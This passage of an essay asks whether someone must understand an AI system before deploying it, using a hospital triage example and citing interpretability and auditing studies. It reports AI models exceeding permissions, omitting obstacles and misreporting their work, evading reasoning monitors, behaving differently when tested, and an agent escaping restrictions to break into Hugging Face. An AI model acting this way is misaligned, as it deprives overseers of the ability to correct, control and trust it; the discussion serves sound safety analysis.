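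Nobody could pass that test for every page of a safety case that is thousands of pages long. A duty holder could pass it for the main argument, and specialists could pass it for the sections they know, if an office like the design authority also checks how the sections fit together. A frontier AI developer would still have claims that nobody could defend, such as the claim that a model that debates well is honest. A document can make that gap clear to the person who decides whether the run goes ahead, and that person then has to accept the risk or refuse it.

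## Can AI tools supply part of the understanding?

If the writers of a safety case covered only nights, the director of emergency care can't ask the document about weekends. She could ask an AI assistant with access to the hospital's records and software. Suppose that the assistant recalculates old scores with one laboratory value removed at a time, checks which values the night feed omits, and finds the danger before any human does. It could then play one of three roles:

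- **Instrument:** It shows her two scores for the same patient, one with the missing value and one without. She notices the difference, tries other patients, and works out what is wrong.
- **Informant:** It tells her not to rely on low scores at night, and she takes its word for it.
- **Member:** No human at the hospital ever grasps the problem, but the hospital counts the assistant among those who understand the score.

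Whether the software serves as an instrument or an informant depends as much on how the director uses it as on the software itself. If she skims the comparison and remembers only the warning, she has used it as an informant.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Anyone can experiment on a triage score by changing one value at a time. A large language model is much harder to analyse because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Some researchers try to find the parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour, called a circuit, and explain what each part does. Software can now find many circuits automatically, but experts still need a long time to explain them, so researchers have begun giving that job to AI agents.

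Khan, Kohli and colleagues (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026) built an agent that studies one part of a circuit at a time. It records how the part behaves on some examples and guesses what the part does. It then tests the guess, for instance by switching the part off or replacing its output with its output on another example. If the result contradicts the guess, the agent tries again.

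They tested the agent on 84 small circuits whose workings they already knew. With the best of four underlying models, it chose the right label from a list of five for 79 per cent of the parts. An agent that always chose the most common label would have scored 44 per cent. Its written descriptions did worse, scoring at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). The stronger models usually made sensible guesses but were weak at checking them, which is the step a busy person would most like to hand over. They planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or never reached a conclusion.

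Researchers can score an agent this way only when they already know the answer, and even then the score can mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human experts. The agent seemed to do fairly well, but its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite the published explanation of at least one circuit without doing any experiments. The agent didn't mention this while it worked, and it still made mistakes, so the researchers could easily have missed that the model had memorized the explanation. The agent's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results, so it did rely partly on evidence.

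The experts were sometimes wrong too. They had named one part for attending to the previous word, but in 150 other texts it attended most to that word only 42 per cent of the time.

An auditing agent questions a model and may also inspect its internal activity, looking for behaviour the developer didn't intend. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for such agents. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. Their agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its habit. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

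| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent worse. Models that the researchers pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. It also failed to see what good evidence meant. One tool pointed to features connected with programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Gogoll describes the same failure in people, who can know an important fact without seeing why it matters. The average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent on the models hardest to audit, though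 a stronger agent might do better.

Even with the best tool, all ten guesses were wrong in 42 per cent of runs. The list can still help someone who can test each guess, because checking a guess is usually easier than thinking of the right one. Without testing them, a person can't tell which guesses, if any, are right.

An instrument also has to show people something they can grasp. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys doubted that this is always possible, because he thought machine learning systems can represent the world in ways that don't translate into human terms. A psychiatrist who tells a system to measure the thickness of the brain's cortex can say why that thickness matters, but may be unable to interpret a feature the system constructed on its own. The article replies that scientists still control many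 other parts of the work, and that control comes in degrees. If so, a tool can improve somebody's understanding without making the whole model transparent.

### Taking the tool's word

Hardwig's physicists relied on numbers they hadn't checked, and the ward manager can rely on a one-line warning from the developer. A sufficiently reliable AI tool could give her the same warning. When the system is a language model, the obvious source of information is the model itself, since it can write out its reasoning or explain an answer on request.

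In 2025, Anthropic compared Claude's written reasoning with the computation inside the model. When Claude adds two numbers, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it did the sum, Claude instead describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. When the researchers gave Claude an incorrect hint, it sometimes made up steps that led to the suggested answer.

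More recent models' explanations do contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted how each of them would answer about a slightly different patient, both with and without seeing its explanation. If $a_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ is their accuracy with it, the explanation removes this share of their errors:

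$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

The explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of errors. A rise in accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, for example, would mean removing 8 of every 30 errors, or 27 per cent. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack.

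However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its stated reason was that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Anyone who believed this clear, principled explanation would have misunderstood the model's behaviour.

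The predictors in this experiment were AI models, so we don't know how much the explanations would help people. A single explanation may also be a poor guide, because a model can give different answers and explanations when someone repeats the same question (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own state change with the framing of a situation even when the state doesn't. Written reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve, since GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

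For the most capable models, about one explanation in 14 misled every predictor. The director might accept that rate from a tool that suggests where to look, because she can check a lead with a telephone call, but she shouldn't accept it from a tool that tells her the patients are safe. Keeping these uses separate may be difficult, because staff who get used to warnings will start to take the lack of one as a sign that the patients are safe.

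### Does the tool's own understanding count?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People could use its vaccines, but nobody could say why they work, or carry on if the oracle disappeared. Heidari and Mohseni think such a world would have knowledge but have lost something science exists to provide.

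They agree with Boyd that a group can understand something even if no member grasps all of it. But they require the understanding to be spread across the group's human members, who must together be able to explain and challenge a claim, keep the skills to do so, and pass those skills on to new members. Otherwise, a group could count as understanding something that none of its people grasped at all.

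This seems to exclude the assistant as a member, and Heidari and Mohseni consider five objections. One is that scientists already depend on experts whose work they can't follow, so depending on AI is nothing new. They reply that when we depend on a human expert, somebody in the community still understands, and we can question that person and hold them to account. The point about questioning is weak, since an AI assistant will answer as many questions as we ask. Accountability is a stronger reason, because the hospital can discipline a developer who gives careless answers, or stop hiring them, and the developer knows this. An AI system currently has no reputation or career at stake, although the company that made it does.

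Another objection is that a capable AI could join the community. Heidari and Mohseni answer that its understanding wouldn't be *human* understanding, which is the aim they are defending. A critic who values understanding wherever it occurs will find this circular. Their better argument is that people who don't understand a system can't correct it or decide together how to use it. Such people also can't confirm that the AI in their community is reliable without some check that doesn't rest entirely on AI. Heidari and Mohseni allow that AI systems might one day answer for their claims as scientists do, and that communities might then accept them as members, but they think people would still need to understand for themselves.

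The case for excluding the assistant is stronger in the debate about responsibility than in science, because the tracing condition requires a human. A family asking why their father waited all night can't get an answer from someone who only owns the system that detected the danger.

Heidari and Mohseni also consider the objection that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. They reply that when people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other humans, such as toolmakers and specialists. This overstates how much understanding was passed on in some large projects, such as climate models that rely on inherited code.

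They are more convincing when they say that older tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the whole job, including the checking. Their example is a large set of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. A computer can confirm that many of the proofs are correct, but that doesn't tell mathematicians why the theorems are true. By contrast, in the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, a computer checked the cases but humans designed the strategy.

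The hardest objection is that insisting on understanding could lead to deaths. If an AI discovers that a drug works, patients shouldn't have to wait until someone can explain it. Heidari and Mohseni agree, and doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it. They would let people use such a result once they have tested it, provided that they label it as verified but not understood. This is sensible, but it means accepting that people can sometimes use a result responsibly without understanding it. It also relies heavily on the tests. A clinical trial can justify using a drug on patients like those in the trial, but without understanding why the drug works, doctors may not know when to expect it to fail.

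Finally, people would still have to choose our goals even if an AI knew our values perfectly. Heidari and Mohseni compare letting the AI choose to predicting an election and cancelling the vote. Even a correct prediction wouldn't give the winner any authority. The assistant might correctly predict that the public would accept slightly longer waits for minor injuries in return for faster care for the very ill, but accountable people would still have to make that choice.

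### Could the tool be part of the person?

Andy Clark and David Chalmers would question the line between people and their tools. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), they describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook. It matters to their argument that he always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds in it.

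A director who always has the assistant at hand might say that its understanding is likewise part of hers. If we tested her without it, she could object that we wouldn't test Otto without his notebook. This is a fair objection to banning all tools, since nobody would ask the plotter on the USS Palau to work out the ship's position without a chart.

But Otto's notebook helps him remember an address, not understand anything. He also wrote the entries himself, whereas the assistant produces explanations the director has never considered, and its supplier could change the assistant overnight. The main difficulty is that Otto trusts his notebook automatically. If the director trusts the assistant that way, she won't notice when one of its explanations is misleading. If she checks its explanations, she is treating it as an outside source, not as part of her own mind.

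People may not usually check their own memories, but one person's bad memory doesn't make everyone else forget the same thing. If the developer, the IT staff and the director all consult the same AI model, however, they could all make the same mistake at the same time. The hospital would then lose much of the protection of having several people look at a problem.

### Why it feels like understanding

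People are poor at distinguishing what they understand from what others understand, even when no AI is involved. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) demonstrated this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*. They described invented natural phenomena to nearly 700 volunteers in four online experiments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*. Although the descriptions never explained how the phenomena worked, people rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood a phenomenon than when they read that scientists didn't yet.

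The effect disappeared when the scientists kept their explanation secret. People seem to feel they understand something if they could, in principle, get the explanation from someone else. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, reports the same general effect in China. An always-available AI assistant seems likely to produce this feeling too, although these experiments didn't test one.

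At the hospital, the developer, the IT staff and the ward manager might each feel that they understand the score because they know their colleagues understand the rest. That feeling would make them less likely to call one another. An AI assistant that any of them could consult might make the problem worse if none of them consulted it.

Fluent explanations can also create false confidence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Michael Chromik and colleagues, who gave people explanations of an AI system's behaviour. Participants felt they understood the system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people interpreted charts about AI models, with and without explanations written by another AI. On average, they said they understood the charts better with the explanations. But Chromik's results give us reason to distrust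 people's ratings of their own understanding.

Some explanations help people predict what a model will do. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated the price of a house and the price an AI would predict for it. Some saw how much each feature of the house affected the AI's prediction. Others saw how a change to the house would alter the prediction, either as a single value or as a range. Only the explanations with ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. An explanation can therefore be accurate without helping the reader much.

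In 2024, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned scientists in *Nature* about a similar problem. Heidari and Mohseni note that Messeri and Crockett were concerned about illusions of understanding and about monocultures, in which many researchers come to rely on the same methods. The two problems could reinforce each other, because when everybody uses the same tool, a researcher with a mistaken idea is less likely to meet someone who disagrees.

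### A test with the tool switched off

People can't rely on feeling that they understand, so the hospital needs a way to test understanding. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that using AI matters less than whether people "can answer for the work without it". They disclose that Claude drafted their reply to the objection about AI members from Heidari's points, and that she then edited it. By their own test, the argument in that reply is theirs if they can defend it without Claude.

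For a decision about an AI system, a person's understanding is their own if they can do three things without the tool:

- explain in their own words how the system produces the result that matters;
- predict reasonably well what it will do in new cases that the tool hasn't discussed;
- name an observation that would show the tool's explanation to be wrong, and obtain it in a way that doesn't depend on the tool.

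Sloman's *Ignorance and the Community of Knowledge* reports that people felt less sure they understood a policy after explaining how it would work, but not after giving reasons for their views. The hospital should therefore begin by asking the director how the score could go wrong at night, not why she supports using it.

Suppose she has read the assistant's report and closed it. A colleague describes two patients with the same symptoms, one who arrives at noon and one who arrives at midnight without the crucial laboratory value. She should be able to say which score to distrust, whether it will be too high or too low, and how to check, such as by having a doctor examine twenty low-scoring patients one night. She doesn't have to reproduce the calculation, and she can rely on the doctor, whom she can question and hold to account.

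Asking a second AI model whether the first was right is a weaker check, because both may have learned the same mistake. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, the model used to grade the agent's answers also seemed to have memorized one of the published explanations.

The same test works for people responsible for only one part. The IT staff could take it on the data feed and the developer on the score, so the test doesn't require one person to understand everything. If the director fails it, she can still act on the assistant's warning, and probably should. But the hospital shouldn't count her as someone who understands the problem, and it needs to find someone else who does.

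If nobody passes, the hospital can mark the claim in its safety case as verified but not understood, as long as people have at least tested it. Heidari and Mohseni would prioritize explaining the results whose failure would do the most harm. A claim that staff rely on when they leave sick people in a waiting room overnight should be among the first explained.

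## If one person had to understand it, could frontier AI be deployed responsibly?

After an afternoon's reading and a few checks, the director of emergency care can know how a triage score goes wrong at night. Nobody can get to know a frontier model that way, and even its developers can't explain most of what happens inside it. So anyone who thinks that one person must understand a system before others may use it seems to face a drastic argument:

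1. An organisation can deploy a system responsibly only if at least one person adequately understands it.
2. Nobody adequately understands any frontier model.
3. Therefore, no organisation can deploy a frontier model responsibly.

The conclusion follows if "adequately understands" means the same thing in both premises. The phrase could refer to the model's inner workings (how it produces its answers) or to its capabilities and effects (what it can do, where it fails and what its use does to people). The second premise is easier to defend if it is about inner workings, while the first is easier to defend if it is about capabilities and effects, which are what the tracing condition mentions. Anyone who wants the conclusion has to defend both premises using the same meaning.

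### What developers can see inside

The second premise is true of AI systems' inner workings, and people in the industry admit it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that when an AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another. He contrasts this with ordinary software, which does what it does because somebody programmed it to.

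Researchers had by then learned to find combinations of a model's artificial neurons that represent a recognisable concept, such as music that expresses discontent. They call these combinations features. Anthropic had found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, researchers had found about 3 per cent at best. They could also trace a few circuits, which are the steps by which features combine. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei expected to find millions of circuits, and he accepted that even with a complete catalogue of them, nobody would immediately know how to make a model safer.

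He bet that researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems inside advanced models between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems by 2027. Researchers have made progress since, but even the best tool in the *AuditBench* tests often failed to expose a model's hidden habit. Reading a model's written reasoning may also be getting less useful. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

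Amodei wrote in the essay that models behaved in unexpected ways, but that none of this had yet become a major concern. That assessment is now outdated, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face.

### Airliners, anaesthetics and lithium

If responsible use required somebody to understand a system's inner workings, we would have to give up many things besides AI. The usual examples are airliners, anaesthetics and the drug lithium, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

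Airliners have a strong safety record even though no one person is an expert on every part, which is a good reply to anyone who demands such an expert for AI. But somebody understands the engines and somebody else understands the wings, while a frontier model has parts that nobody understands. The airliner example therefore supports spreading understanding across many people, but it gives no reason to accept gaps in what they collectively understand.

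Medicine offers closer comparisons. Scientists still dispute exactly how general anaesthetics remove consciousness and how lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. In 1949, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium had calmed ten patients with mania. In the same year, American companies withdrew salt substitutes made from lithium after several people died, and one of Cade's patients died of lithium poisoning the next year. A blood test later made the drug much safer. Doctors usually aim for about 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles of lithium per litre of blood serum and expect signs of poisoning above roughly 1.5. They also learned which patients shouldn't take it and how to recognise the early symptoms of an overdose. Doctors gained all this knowledge of lithium's capabilities and effects without settling how it works.

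Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take a similar view of AI. They argue that people can responsibly use a system they don't fully understand, and perhaps couldn't, if they have good character, sound judgement and "minimal sufficient knowledge" of how it functions. In one of their examples, security staff use software that flags possible threats. When it flags an unarmed man, a member of staff checks the video and the man comes to no harm. If the same software controls a weapon beyond the range of its operators, nobody can make that check.

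Wood and Rebera make a good case that judgement can replace some technical knowledge, but judgement still depends on facts. If nobody has discovered that a weapon confuses lorries with missile launchers on wet ground, even the wisest commander can't allow for it. So a great deal depends on how much "minimal sufficient knowledge" includes, and on whether anyone can get it.

Getting it is harder for a frontier model than for lithium. Lithium today is the same substance that Cade used, but Wood and Rebera point out that developers can retrain a model before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. Doctors prescribe lithium for a handful of conditions, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Some users also try to trick the model into misbehaving, and Amodei notes that developers discover which tricks work only by trying them. A patient's blood doesn't change because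 someone is testing it, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some AI models can tell a test from real use and behave differently.

The comparison with anaesthesia also assumes an anaesthetist who watches the patient throughout and can act within seconds. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

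The first premise is therefore false if it means that someone must know a system's inner workings, but plausible if it means that someone must know its capabilities and effects. Medicine supports the second reading, since nobody was measuring the blood of the people who died from salt substitutes. On that reading, the argument depends on whether anyone knows enough about what frontier models do.

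### How well do developers know what a model can do?

OpenAI evidently knew about important faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside the company could use it. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint, OpenAI also faced a trade-off between a model that persists with difficult work and one that stays within its limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, could explain all this to reporters without identifying which of the model's billions of numbers caused the faults.

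But a few bad results can show that a model is unfit for a job, while good results can't show nearly as much. Suppose that a model passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure. A true failure rate of $p$ would produce that record with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Even after 1,000 perfect runs, we can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail 3,000 times daily.

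This calculation is also too generous, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that current methods often fail to predict how a model will perform in the real world, either because the scores are inflated or because the test conditions are too different. The report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, adds that models now exploit loopholes in the tests more often, according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*.

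It is also difficult to say where a strong model's abilities end. METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures how long a task AI agents can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which we can write as

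$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human's time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

To locate $h$, METR needs some tasks that the agent completes and others that it doesn't. The best agents now complete some of METR's hardest tasks, so few failures remain to show where the curve should fall. For Claude Opus 4.6, the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. With so few failures, choices made in the analysis also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of older models by less.

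A time horizon measured in one field may be a poor guide to performance in another. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. At that ratio, a model that could handle ten hours of programming would manage only 6 to 15 minutes of clicking through a hospital's booking system, which the director couldn't have guessed from the headline figure.

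OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November and illustrates both sides. Its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. So OpenAI knew of a fault resembling one that had stopped GPT-6.1, and presumably judged this one tolerable. OpenAI also reported more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested, which makes its test results less reassuring.

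It is less clear that any one person understands all this evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to trick the model, health advice, deception, unplanned messages between agents and much else, with separate contributions from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The part on the most dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. Informed readers can also disagree about what the results mean. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts most of OpenAI's main claims but finds others unjustified, including the claim that the model can't hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

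Whether anyone understands a model well enough depends on what they want it for. Let $U(x,m,u)$ mean that person $x$ understands model $m$ well enough for use $u$. To rule out every deployment of $m$, the second premise would have to say

$$\forall u\;\neg\exists x\;U(x,m,u).$$

Even if one person had to understand a frontier model, some uses of it would probably still be responsible. A doctor who has checked several hundred discharge letters drafted by a model knows the mistakes it tends to make, and she still reads each letter before it goes out. But surely nobody understands the model well enough for some other uses, and the requirement would rule those out. Letting it act unsupervised on the hospital's network, with access to every patient's record, is probably one of them.

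### Four ways out, and their costs

Where the argument succeeds, an organisation can accept the conclusion and hold the model back. Patients then go without whatever help the model would have given them, and the developer may lose business to a less careful rival. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's restraint over GPT-6.1 lasted less than two months. OpenAI released the model's replacement days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

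Waiting helps most if researchers use the time to learn something. Amodei thinks even a one- or two-year lead over China could determine whether tools for looking inside models work before AI transforms society. Holding back a release doesn't remove the danger inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

A second option is to require only an understanding of capabilities and effects, as doctors do with lithium. This carries little risk where mistakes appear quickly and are easy to undo. In other cases, people have to trust that the model will keep behaving as it did in the tests, and without knowing why it behaved well, they can't predict when it might stop. The hospital might accept this level of understanding for discharge letters but not for drug doses.

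Organisations can also reduce how much they need to understand by limiting what a system is allowed to do. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company therefore restricted the most advanced of these abilities to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that another programme will later give access to more people who defend computer systems. Until then, a hospital's security staff can't use these abilities to find their own weak points. The limits also have to hold, because a model that is only allowed to write letters still has its other abilities. OpenAI had to adjust what GPT-6.2 refuses to do after finding that people could trick it more easily than before.

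The remaining option is integrated understanding, with one person who answers for the decision. At the hospital, the director would decide whether the specialists' evidence is good enough for her intended use. This takes staff and time, and the accountable person may end up approving tools without really judging them. Wood and Rebera suggest treating human judgement as a finite resource, and a director who must approve forty AI tools in a month may have little left for the last ten.

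The hospital could combine these options by allowing a model only to draft letters, relying on tests of how well it drafts them, and holding the director responsible for that choice.

### Do current rules require understanding?

Existing rules seldom ask for a person who understands a whole system. They more often ask for someone who could understand the relevant limits, or someone who will answer for the result:

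| Rule | Who must understand? | Who must answer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers must be able to understand relevant capacities and limits | Mainly the companies |
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators, with the help of training | Commanders and operators, under the laws of war |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | A named manager, as far as reasonable care requires | The same manager |
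| AI developers' internal policies | Nobody expressly | Named leaders, to their own company |

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that overseers can understand it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14's wording is close to the tracing condition's phrase "in the position to understand". Several overseers may share the work, and for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two people usually have to confirm each match separately. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A frontier model falls under them only when somebody builds it into a high-risk system. The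 Act's separate rules for the most capable models require developers to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to name a person who understands the model.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons comes closer to the tracing condition. Under its 2023 version, commanders and operators are expected to use training and doctrine to understand how a weapon's autonomy works and what its capabilities and limits are in realistic conditions. They must also use the weapon with appropriate care and within the laws of war. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this when the military need is urgent. The officials who approve a weapon are not the commanders who later use it, so programmers could still know of a limit that the commanders don't, and the directive relies on training to close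 that gap.

AI developers have appointed responsible people of their own. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve the release of models that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's guidelines make the leaders of a training run responsible for its safety case. Neither arrangement tests whether these people have understood the evidence. The people responsible also answer to an employer that can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did, not to the people a model might harm.

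Britain's rules for banks address that weakness. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on the financial crisis found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. Like a duty holder in military aviation, the manager may rely on specialists. But under Financial Conduct Authority guidance, a manager can breach this duty by approving transactions without sufficiently understanding their risks, or by accepting implausible explanations from subordinates without testing them.

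In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't access their money. Five years later, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier that ran the new system, or that the bank had enough evidence the supplier was ready. The regulator expected him to question the assurances he received, but not to understand every line of the supplier's software.

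A similar regime would be harder to apply to AI. A regulator can compare a banker's precautions with decades of ordinary practice, but AI developers have few settled practices for testing agents. Even a careful executive couldn't be sure of having done enough, and others could excuse carelessness by claiming to have done what everyone else did. Still, the regime would have made a difference in July 2026, because investigators could have used a statement of responsibilities to identify which executive at OpenAI had to make sure that the test computers were isolated. They could then have asked that person what evidence there was that they were.
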